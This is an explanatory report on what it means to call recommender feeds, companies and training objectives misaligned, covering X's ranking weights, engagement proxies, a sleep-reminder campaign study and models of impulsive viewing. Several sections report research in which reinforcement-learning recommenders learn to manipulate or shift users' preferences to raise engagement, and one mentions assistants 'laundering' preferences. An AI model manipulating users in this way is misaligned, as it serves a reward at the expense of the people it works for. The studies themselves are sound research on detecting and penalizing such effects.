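# Calling Recommender Systems, Companies and Training Processes Misaligned

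## The usage and the terms it needs

In current writing about technology, misalignment means a gap between what a system, company or training procedure selects for and what some person or group wants from it. The word is most familiar from discussions of artificial intelligence, where it usually describes a machine whose goals differ from those of the people who built it. Writers also apply it to things that may have no goals, such as a social media feed that ranks posts by the reactions they are likely to get, a company that bases its decisions on quarterly results, or a formula that scores a model's errors during training.

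In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the posts that the site's ranking favored. They concluded that the favored posts were "misaligned with many users' own values".

Companies are also called misaligned, often by implication. In their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon blamed the big feeds for "side effects on users and society" and suggested that people could put pressure on the industry by "working for more aligned companies". This implies that other companies are less aligned.

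Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* criticizes training formulas. It reports on a workshop the nonprofit held in September 2020 for researchers, platform managers and journalists. The report traces many faults of recommender systems, the software that picks items for people from a large stock, to "mismatches between a theoretical concept and how it's operationalized". For example, designers of early news recommenders wanted to find articles of value to the reader, but had the software predict whether the reader would click the headline. AI safety researchers call this a misaligned loss function, or outer misalignment, meaning a training objective that fails to capture what its designers intend.

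### Processes, objectives and proxies

All three complaints concern an optimization process, which is any procedure that repeatedly selects options scoring higher on some measure. A feed that sorts posts by a score is one. So is the training of a model, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its error. Natural selection is also one, though nobody runs it. The measure is called the process's objective, such as predicted clicks or a training loss (the error score that training lowers). When Vendrov and Nixon described the push for clicks and viewing time as one of the "most powerful optimization processes in the world", they included the thousands of engineers who work on it as well as the software.

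In this report, an agent is a system that has goals and chooses actions because they serve those goals. A man who takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry is an agent, while a sorting program that puts the highest number on top need not be. Economists use "agent" differently, for whoever does a task on another's behalf, and their models of misaligned incentives (rewards that give one party a reason to act against another's interests) use the word in that sense.

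The economists' other party, the principal, is the person or body on whose behalf someone or something does a task. The operator is the company or body that runs the process and sets its objective. The two roles are easy to tell apart with a hired gardener but harder with a free social network, because users would like to think the feed works for them while advertisers pay for it. One essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center on free speech at Columbia University, describes feed algorithms as "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". This is a claim about who the principal is, and a reader can dispute it while accepting every fact about the ranking. The standard is the set of interests or values against which someone judges a process aligned or misaligned, and a claim that leaves it out is incomplete.

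A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they really want. The proxies used by recommender systems have changed over time. Partnership on AI describes how GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked readers of the Usenet discussion boards in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and how Netflix at first relied on star ratings. Most people would not bother to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. This recorded behavior, which now includes likes, replies and viewing time, is called engagement. Designers adopted it because the data was plentiful and cheap to collect. It also suits operators, since nobody is using a product if nobody engages with it, so even public broadcasters such as the BBC rely on it.

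The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The law is popularly stated as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Some of the harm comes from selection alone. Suppose an article's click score is the sum of its value to the reader and the extra pull of its headline, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Among articles with very high scores, on average half of the excess score over an ordinary article comes from value and half from headline pull. These articles are still better on average than a random pick, so the proxy is useful, but it overstates how good they are. If headline pull has twice the standard deviation of value, only a fifth of the excess comes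 from value.

The rest of the damage comes from publishers, who write headlines for clicks once they learn that clicks bring readers. Headlines then vary more in how strongly they attract clicks, so the same score is weaker evidence of what users value than it was before. Partnership on AI places clickbait in this gap between what users click and what they value.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

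X's feed is the easiest large feed to describe because X publishes much of its code. X (2026) describes the main stages in its notes for a May 2026 release. The last step below feeds back into the earlier ones.

1. Gather candidates. When a user opens the app, the software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and words that the user has muted.
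2. Predict each reaction. A model takes the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for every candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, block its author, report it and so on.
3. Add the predictions with weights. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number that the operator has chosen, and sums the results. Unwelcome reactions such as blocks and reports carry negative weights.
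4. Sort. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, after some corrections, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.
5. Retrain on the response. The operator records what users did with the posts they saw and trains the model on the record.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read X's later August code with an AI model's help, reports that the system makes about sixty predictions for each of a few thousand candidate posts, keeps fifty posts after scoring and shows the user thirty-five.

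Written as a formula, step 3 is

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

where P is a predicted probability and w its weight. Take a feed with only two reactions, in which a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. The weights and the probabilities are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
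| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.85 |

Post B ranks first, although a user is four times as likely to like post A. Post A might be a friend's holiday photograph and post B a remark that makes people want to argue. The calculation gives the same weight to a reply that thanks the author as to one that insults him.

The order also depends on the weight of a reply, which someone at the operator sets, rather than any user. With these probabilities, the two posts tie at a weight of about 2.1 (0.15 divided by 0.07). A lower weight puts A first and a higher one puts B first, even if the users and predictions stay the same.

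Real weights are public, at least for X. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted at the time, and X published a fuller set of weights on August 13, 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title means that copying a link is worth forty times a like, the August configuration gave a like 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20. So the tenfold ratio between a reply and a like is realistic. The company keeps adjusting the figures. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's thread and a weak source, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52 by late September.

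The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and rare reactions need large weights to affect the total at all. So giving a reply ten times the weight of a like doesn't mean X thinks a reply is ten times as good. Online commentators missed this when they saw that a report had a weight of −234 and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them, explaining that the model predicts a report, on average, more than a thousand times less often than a like.

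The negative weights can still change the order. Under the August weights, post A scores 0.15 and post B scores 0.425. If post B also has a predicted 1-in-500 chance of being reported, which is very high by X's account, it loses 0.468 and drops below A. An engagement formula can therefore take some of what users dislike into account. How much depends on whether annoyed users report the post or write an angry reply.

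Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked and reposted tended to fit their stated values, while the posts they replied to fitted less well and, for Democrats, ran slightly against those values. They suggest that retraining could create a loop in which users reply to posts they object to, the model learns to predict more such replies, and the ranking then shows them more such posts. Their data are consistent with this loop, but they acknowledge that they did not test it causally. Stanford University's press summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes further and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures for likes and reposts do not support that claim.

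### Where the word came from

To align things originally meant to put them in a line, as a mechanic does with the wheels of a car. Misalignment in this sense is a physical fact and doesn't imply that the misaligned things have wishes. The word was later applied to interests. Managers and economists speak of aligning a chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, usually by paying the executive in shares, and in this use both sides do have wishes.

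The worry about misalignment is older than the term. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* about the moral and technical consequences of automation. He warned that if people give a machine a task and cannot interfere once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He was thinking partly of old stories in which a wish is granted literally and ruins the person who made it. In the 2010s Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took up the warning under the label "value alignment", meaning that a machine's objective should match human values. Russell was mainly concerned with very capable future systems, but in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he also used social media feeds as an example of a simple objective with bad results.

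Vendrov and Nixon made the feeds their main subject. They wrote for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out where money and labor do the most good, and who call a problem worth working on a "cause area." By aligning recommender systems they meant any work that brings widely used recommenders closer to their users' values. Their main example was a feed that serves what people would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate, rather than what they want in the moment. The first kind of want is close to what is now often called a reflective preference, meaning what a person wants on consideration, which may differ from what the person clicks. They also wanted feeds that take less effort to correct, because they had noticed that Facebook let people rank particular friends higher and that almost nobody did.

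Their case for urgency rested partly on a calculation. Using company figures for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, they estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on recommender-driven sites, or 100 million person-years each year. If a better feed improved those hours by just 1%, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years annually (one such unit is a year of life in full health). The 1% is a guess, and the estimated gain depends on it. Vendrov added a note that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. In 2021 the two attached a correction to the essay, conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative" but maintaining that their main argument did not depend much on that evidence.

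The argument was that recommenders could serve as practice for aligning more powerful AI systems. Recommenders already have billions of users and constant feedback, so researchers could use them to test methods that those systems would need later, such as learning from what people write about their wishes. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the larger problem. They also thought the work could backfire. Success with feeds might lead people to trust AI systems that don't deserve it, and a partly aligned feed that reduces anger would also reduce justified anger, such as anger at a government that failed to prepare for a hurricane.

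Vendrov and Nixon also asked why companies had not already built better feeds, if such feeds are worth so much. They answered that the research is hard and that its results are a public good, so each company has reason to leave the expense to others. This explanation doesn't require anyone at the companies to wish users ill. Readers who think engagement is more profitable than satisfaction will find it generous to the companies. Vendrov and Nixon did list the possibility that aligned feeds have little commercial value, but they set it aside.

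Since then the word has become common in research on feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* contrasts "value-aligned" rankings with "engagement-aligned" ones. Its experiments, from 2025, re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by the values they said were important to them. Participants then tried to identify which version was which without being told. The two terms are useful because they show that the default feed is aligned with something. The same ranking can be aligned with engagement and, critics say, misaligned with the user's values.

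*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes the problem to the training signal. In a fast-moving feed, clicks and views mostly record quick emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns patterns of reactive behavior more than reflective behavior. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), an interview study of young adults, participants thought that platforms put engagement first because it brings in revenue, and one doubted that putting users' values first would be "the most financially advantageous thing to do". So the same word now covers both a badly chosen training signal and a business decision that may be working as the business intends.

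Someone who calls a feed, a company or a loss function misaligned may mean it literally, in the same sense as when people call an AI agent with the wrong goals misaligned. They may be using a metaphor, speaking as if the feed or the company had goals of its own to make a point about its effects. Or they may mean objective mismatch, a separate notion in which the objective that a process optimizes diverges from a stated standard, with no claim that the process has goals.

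## What exactly is being called misaligned

People who say "the algorithm is misaligned" may be referring to any of five things: the objective, the model that the operator trains to optimize it, the operator itself, the loop in which users and the model keep changing each other, or the market in which operators compete. The claim can be true of one and false of the rest, and each requires different evidence.

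*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a feed that can serve as the example. It belongs to one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The app plays one video after another, and a typical user gets about 400 a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The company ranks videos much as X ranks posts, with weights that suit its business goals. It earns money from advertisements and from commissions on products and on the virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers.

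In the spring of 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of users, and stopped adding it once a user had been shown one of them. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours, and eight weeks later it was still spending 3.6% more.

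### Five places to look for the fault

Critics who object to the objective claim that the score rewards the wrong thing, so even a model with perfect predictions would produce a bad feed. On the Chinese platform, the score adds up predicted viewing time, likes, shares and similar actions, so an hour of viewing that replaces an hour of the user's sleep can still raise a video's score. The critics are right if, by the standard they have named, the top-scoring videos are worse than others the platform could have shown.

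Viewers' regret alone doesn't prove that the score counts the wrong thing, because the model may have predicted their behavior incorrectly. A better test is to consider only the correct predictions. If the model predicted that people would watch a video to the end, and they did, but many of them regretted it the next morning, the fault lies in what the score counts.

The problem can also be in the model, when it predicts users' reactions wrongly. Luo and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between the system's beliefs about what users like and what users really like, and they explain how it can last. If the model underestimates a user's interest in celebrities, it seldom shows that user celebrity videos, so it collects few reactions that could correct the error. If updating the ranking also takes substantial resources, those few reactions may never justify an update. To find such errors,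 an operator can show some videos regardless of their scores and compare the predicted reactions with the real ones.

According to the researchers, the sleep campaign accidentally made the model more accurate. The reminders revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the model had missed, and it was updated to reflect that interest. The model became better aligned with users' tastes, and people stayed up later. Anyone who demands that a platform fix its misaligned algorithm should say which part they mean, because a more accurate model can make a bad objective more harmful.

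Critics who blame the operator usually mean that the company prefers outcomes that violate the standard, or at least knows about them and leaves the ranking weights unchanged. The evidence for that is what the company knew and what it did next. The campaign's result is weak evidence of the company's motives, since a company that wants its users to sleep could have produced it. The motives were also mixed. Luo and colleagues report that the platform presented the campaign as social responsibility, expected sleep-deprived users to eventually leave, and saw a chance to study its ranking. They add that a platform could use such campaigns deliberately to discover tastes it had missed. If this platform ran the same campaign again, knowing the result, that would be much better evidence of its aims than the original campaign.

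The feedback loop is a separate candidate for what is misaligned because a bad outcome can build up over many rounds even if nothing looks wrong in any one of them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* illustrates this with the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists from a list sorted by earlier downloads. Songs that got a few early downloads moved up the list and so got more. The same song could succeed in one copy of the experiment and fail in another, and its quality, which the researchers measured separately, was a poor guide to its popularity. The ranking was simple, with no personal data or elaborate model, and the problem came from feeding the download counts back into the list.

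A claim about the loop is true if the outcome would shrink once the operator stopped feeding users' reactions back into the model. Luo and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. Use stayed up after the bonus ended, and the mix of videos shifted toward games and anime and away from books and current affairs. They argue that a novelty effect would have faded and not spread across so many categories.

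But these are small shifts in the feed to explain such a large rise in night use. Games made up 3.92% of the feed, and that share rose by 3.85%, or about 0.15 percentage points. Only about one user in six saw a reminder because of the bonus, so the change for those users was perhaps one percentage point. Freezing the model for half of the users who got the bonus would have tested the explanation more directly.

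Someone who blames the market assumes that no single company could do much better on its own. That is true if a platform that gave up late-night viewing would lose its users to a rival, along with the revenue it needs to afford the change. Data from one app can't show whether this would happen. If the feed shut off at 1 a.m. and people opened another app instead, they would sleep no more than before. Luo and colleagues measured time on the platform itself, so the extra night use may have come out of sleep or out of time on a competitor's app. Settling the question would require following users across apps, or comparing the effects of a change by one platform with those of a rule that changes all of them at once.

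### When a recommender can gain by changing its users

None of these claims requires the feed to have goals. Whether it really has none depends partly on how its software learns.

The Chinese feed and X's both score a video by the reactions the model expects to that video. Watching it may change what the user likes next month, but that change doesn't raise the video's score. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning instead tries to maximize engagement over a long series of recommendations, usually counting later engagement for somewhat less. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Here the actions are recommendations and the reward is engagement.

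In an invented example, a user finishes 30% of the cooking videos she is shown and 20% of the gossip videos, but after five gossip videos she comes to like them and finishes 60%. A ranker that maximizes only the next reaction will always choose cooking, and she will finish an average of six videos out of twenty. A recommender that maximizes the total will show her twenty gossip videos. She will finish an average of one of the first five and nine of the other fifteen, so changing her taste raises the total to ten. This strategy is ahead after only seven videos. The recommender can find it by trying enough sequences, without anyone programming it to favor gossip.

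Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, they built a small simulation to see whether a standard learning method would discover it. The program made thirty recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users had a fixed starting probability of clicking on posts from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for instance, clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on the others 10%. They added one rule, loosely based on studies of polarization: a user who sees posts from the opposing side becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side.

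The program learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what the user liked. Then it recommended mostly right-wing posts, which this user rarely clicked. For the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist's tastes did not respond to the posts, and the program recommended what the centrist already liked. It used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

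A crude program that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned rewards similar to those of the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their program kept arriving at manipulation when a harmless strategy was nearly as good. An operator who banned the manipulative strategy would also have lost little, at least in this simulation.

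They also offer a test that bears on agency. A program is exploiting user tampering if it would recommend something different in some situation had it learned in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. This comes close to testing whether the program chooses recommendations because of their effect on the user, as the definition of an agent requires. But the test is too broad, since a ranker that merely kept up with users' changing tastes might also behave differently in that world. A better sign is that the program gave up more clicks than it needed to learn the user's tastes, in order to get more clicks later.

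*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how an operator might detect such changes before releasing a recommender and train against them. In its simulations, users' tastes tended to drift toward those the feed's offerings could more easily satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximized the user's next reaction with one that used reinforcement learning.

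To judge the changes, they asked how engaging the chosen items would have been to the same users with their starting tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random case stands in for how people might change without a recommender. The last column of the table shows reinforcement learning with both comparisons added to its reward. Higher values are better throughout the table.

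| Engagement with the chosen items, judged by | Next reaction only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| the user's starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learning recommender got 31% more engagement than the simpler one, but it gave users content they would not have wanted with their original tastes. The simpler recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a recommender that considers only the user's next reaction can still change people's tastes.

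The added terms repaired most of the damage, which isn't surprising because the researchers trained the program on the same measures they used to grade it. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower with the added terms, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and few companies would consider that a slight drop.

Real operators can't look up their users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer tastes from records of what users saw and chose. Its estimates were sometimes far off, but it still ranked the penalized program above the unpenalized one. This is encouraging for the method, though it provides little evidence about how often real feeds shift tastes because, as the researchers acknowledge, they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate.

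### Incentives that the training method reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that every feed that predicts only the next reaction is harmless in this respect. Auto-induced distributional shift is change that a learning program causes in its own future data, for instance by making users easier to predict. Such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns of. A program has an incentive to cause them if doing so would improve its results. The incentive is revealed to the program if, with enough capacity and training, the program would learn to act on it, and hidden if not. Even a revealed incentive may go unpursued, because the program is too weak or other behavior improves its results more.

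One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own past. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the programs to maximize only the present round, so they should always have defected, and ordinary programs almost always did. The researchers then added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often cooperated. A program that happens to cooperate starts its next round in a better position, scores higher and gets copied. The copying therefore favors programs that behave as if they looked ahead, though none of them does. In a variant without copying, a program that was also set to maximize only the present round kept cooperating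 in three of five runs, because of a quirk in how it estimated its rewards.

They then built a toy news site. Showing a user an article raised that user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed users more than the ordinary recommender did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the site, so their finding is that the outer layer enlarged it. They tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

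The same reasoning may apply to an ordinary company. Suppose engineers try several versions of a ranker for a month each and keep the one with the most engagement at the end. Each version predicts only the next reaction, but this selection favors any version that makes users more engaged over the month, including by changing what they like. A toy news site can't show whether such trials are long enough, and the versions different enough, for this to matter in practice.

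### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue that only some unintended effects of AI systems are alignment problems. They call a misalignment strategic if the learner changes the world while it is still optimizing its reward, and agnostic if the change comes only after people start using the finished product. Their example of an agnostic effect is binge viewing, which emerged once Netflix was using a recommender trained on records of what viewers watched and liked. They leave open whether the habit is bad and compare it to the methane from cows that people raise for meat. They argue that if every such unintended effect counted as misalignment, every technology would be misaligned and the word would be useless.

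They also prove that a program that learns from a fixed set of examples is never strategic. The examples stay the same whichever model the training settles on, so training can't favor a model for its effect on them. On this view, a model that learns to predict clicks from last year's records may do harm, but it is the same type of harm that cars do.

This holds for a model that an operator trains once. Operators of feeds retrain on what users did with the earlier feed, so each model helps produce the next one's training examples, and the proof doesn't cover the whole cycle. Still, each round of training takes the record as given and gives the model no credit for having changed users. The rise in late-night viewing on the Chinese platform therefore looks agnostic, because the company put the reminders in the feed and the software did not select them for keeping people awake. It would be different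 if some process chose between models by their results over many rounds, as the copying step did for Krueger and colleagues. Two feeds that look identical to users can therefore be classified differently because their operators train them differently.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take a stricter view of reinforcement learning, which they consider unsafe whenever the program learns by acting on the real world. They think training in a simulator can be acceptable if people can recognize a bad outcome when they see one. Someone could then inspect 300 random runs of the trained program and, if all of them looked fine, be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs are bad.

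They doubt that people always have this ability. They imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by making them less intelligent, which nobody reading the conversations would notice. Changes of taste pose the same difficulty. A viewing history that shifts from cooking to gossip over six months doesn't show whether the feed changed the viewer's taste or the viewer got bored with cooking.

### Deployed and language-model recommenders

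Operators of deployed recommender systems do try to account for long-term effects, though often without full reinforcement learning. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that systems in the industry commonly predict whether a user will briefly engage with each item and show the one with the highest chance. It also describes a system at Spotify, simplified from a general reinforcement-learning model, that combines this short-term prediction with a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form with the item. The designers assume that such habits make listeners more satisfied in the long run.

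So the system can choose a recommendation because it is likely to start a habit. The designers deliberately gave the system this incentive to change what people do. Such influence is not necessarily harmful, since a listener may be glad of the new habit.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, predicts which items users will save and return to, as a proxy for keeping users over the long term. The researchers knew of no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly pursued long-term return visits at Pinterest's scale while also addressing which recommendation deserves the credit.

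*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) does use reinforcement learning, with a reward that covers a whole listening session. The method beat conventionally trained models on every estimate of that reward. However, the estimates came from logged data rather than live users, and one estimator gave values on quite a different scale from the logged rewards, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A single session leaves less time than months would to change someone's tastes in ways that raise the reward, but seven videos were enough in the gossip example. Whether one session is enough in practice depends on how quickly real tastes change.

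Recommenders built on language models raise a further worry. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which an assistant that knows a user well gradually shifts the user's wishes in a profitable direction, then appears merely to serve them. This is the same problem as in the gossip example, but with a more persuasive recommender. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it.

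*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) studies a bias that is easier to observe. Language models that choose news, research papers or products for people favor particular sources, sometimes so strongly that the content makes no difference, and simple instructions often fail to stop them. Calling such an assistant misaligned is a complaint about the model. The bias can occur without a reward for engagement or any change in the user, so the simulations of user tampering provide little evidence about it.

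Direct evidence about changing tastes is hard to get. As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out, field studies observe real people but are restricted by platforms and tend to be short, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions about people. Luo and colleagues' study is useful here because it covered nine weeks, although it measured what people watched rather than what they would have wanted.

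An operator could get better evidence by running two recommenders for half a year, each with a different group of users. One would be rewarded for users' reactions over months, and the other only for the next reaction. The operator could then offer both groups the same random selection of videos and compare their choices. If the groups' tastes differed, and the first group's had moved toward whatever is easiest to satisfy, that would be good evidence that the long-term reward had changed its users.

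## Whose interests are the standard

Even good evidence that a feed had changed its users' tastes would not show that it was misaligned. To check whether the feed was misaligned, we would also need to know what it should have done instead and in whose interests.

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) wants recommendations to fit the goals of users, system designers and society. Users alone give four possible standards, because what they do, what they say they want, what they endorse on reflection and what is good for them can all differ. The designers' goals and society's interests bring the total to six.

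### One evening, six verdicts

Suppose a man has told a video service that he likes nature documentaries. One evening it offers him a series about an unsolved murder in his region. He watches three episodes in a row and goes to bed at one.

| Standard | What happened | Verdict on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What he does | He watched three episodes to the end | Aligned |
| What he says he wants | He had asked for nature documentaries | Misaligned |
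| What he endorses on reflection | On Saturday he is glad he saw the first episode and wishes he had stopped there | Aligned for one episode, misaligned for two |
| His wellbeing | He slept five hours and had a bad day at work | Misaligned, unless the pleasure outweighed the bad day |
| The operator's aims | He renews his subscription, partly because of the series | Aligned |
| Society's interests | Some viewers begin to harass a man whom the police have cleared | Misaligned |

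The six verdicts don't contradict each other. Two people can agree on everything that happened that evening and still disagree about whether the service is misaligned, because one is thinking of the renewed subscription and the other of the lost sleep.

Operators have the most data on what people do. If what people do is the standard, nobody has to guess what is good for anyone else, but some complaints become impossible to state. For example, if watching three episodes proves that a viewer wanted to watch three, the viewer can't have watched too many.

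Stated wishes avoid this problem. Epstein and colleagues used them when comparing X's feed with the values users said they held. But people may describe the viewer they would like to be, and someone who asks for nature documentaries may be bored by them.

Vendrov and Nixon chose reflective preference as their standard, which drew sharp criticism in the comments under their essay. One of the two had argued there that optimizing for people's considered judgments would probably do a lot of good, even if recommenders cause no particular problem today. A commenter replied by imagining a company that collects such judgments and trains a recommender on them. People might be bad at making these judgments and rule out all their "unvirtuous fun", leaving the service so dull that they stopped using it. The judgments might also come from people unlike most users, so that those who only wanted some mindless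 fun would lose it. The commenter's worry is mostly about measuring reflective preferences badly, but it is still serious because nobody can observe those preferences directly.

Wellbeing differs from reflective preference because people can knowingly choose what makes them less happy. A woman who follows news of a war every evening may sleep worse because of it and still think, after long thought, that she ought to keep following it. Anyone who calls her feed misaligned because of her sleep is overruling her, which may be justified for a child but needs an argument for an adult.

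Outside critics seldom judge a system by its operator's aims, but the company's own engineers do so all the time, for example when a model increases clicks but loses subscribers. By this standard, an engagement-ranked feed can be perfectly aligned and still draw every other complaint in the table.

Society's interests are the hardest to pin down because people disagree about them, and a process with several principals can't satisfy them all when their interests conflict. The harassed man in the example doesn't use the service, so even a well-designed survey of its viewers would not include him.

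### A viewer with two selves

The gap between what people do and what they endorse has the most exact theory. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a person who keeps watching after she would rather have stopped. They compare her to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, so that the host has to decide whether she wants a refill or wants the bowl moved out of reach.

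Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. They call these system 1 and system 2. From the outset they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, and they don't argue for this choice at length.

Three numbers describe the content. Its value, v, is what an average video is worth to the reflective self while she is still interested. Its span, q, is the chance after each video that she stays interested for another. Its moreishness, p, is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self. A fourth number, W, is what the time spent on one video would have been worth to her elsewhere.

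1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. She knows from experience how visits turn out on average, including how often she stays too long.
2. She watches a video. If she is still interested, she gains v and gives up W. If she has lost interest, she gains nothing and still gives up W.
3. With probability p, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
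4. Otherwise the reflective self decides. She stays if she is still interested and leaves if she isn't.

On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos, so a span of 0.9 means ten. Once she has had enough, she watches another p/(1 − p) on average before the reflective self gets a chance to leave. Adding these together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

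If the net value is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Session length is what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by engagement.

Under these formulas, watching can go up while the user becomes worse off, because raising p makes the session longer without changing the part she values. Suppose that W is 1, an average video is worth 1.5 to her, the span is 0.9, and only the moreishness varies.

| Moreishness | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net value to her |
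|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away (19 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

If an operator showed a user increasingly moreish videos, her sessions would grow steadily from ten videos to fifteen, at a moreishness of about 0.83. Just beyond that point she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the setting where the user gets no net benefit. They think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

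The operator can't see the last column. Suppose that instead of making the videos more tempting, it found videos that kept her interested for longer, so she wanted 14 and watched 14. Her net value would be 7. In the fourth row of the table she also watches 14, but her net value is 1. The operator can't tell from session lengths alone which of the two changes it has made.

Engagement and benefit to the user can also diverge without moreishness. In a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If one clear video answers her question and is worth 5 to her, she watches one video and gains 4. If the service offers muddled videos worth 1.5 each and she needs four of them, she gains 2. Her viewing quadruples and her benefit halves, though no impulsive self is involved. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content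 that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the engagement-maximizing content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

Engagement is therefore a reasonable guide on some platforms. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to junk food.

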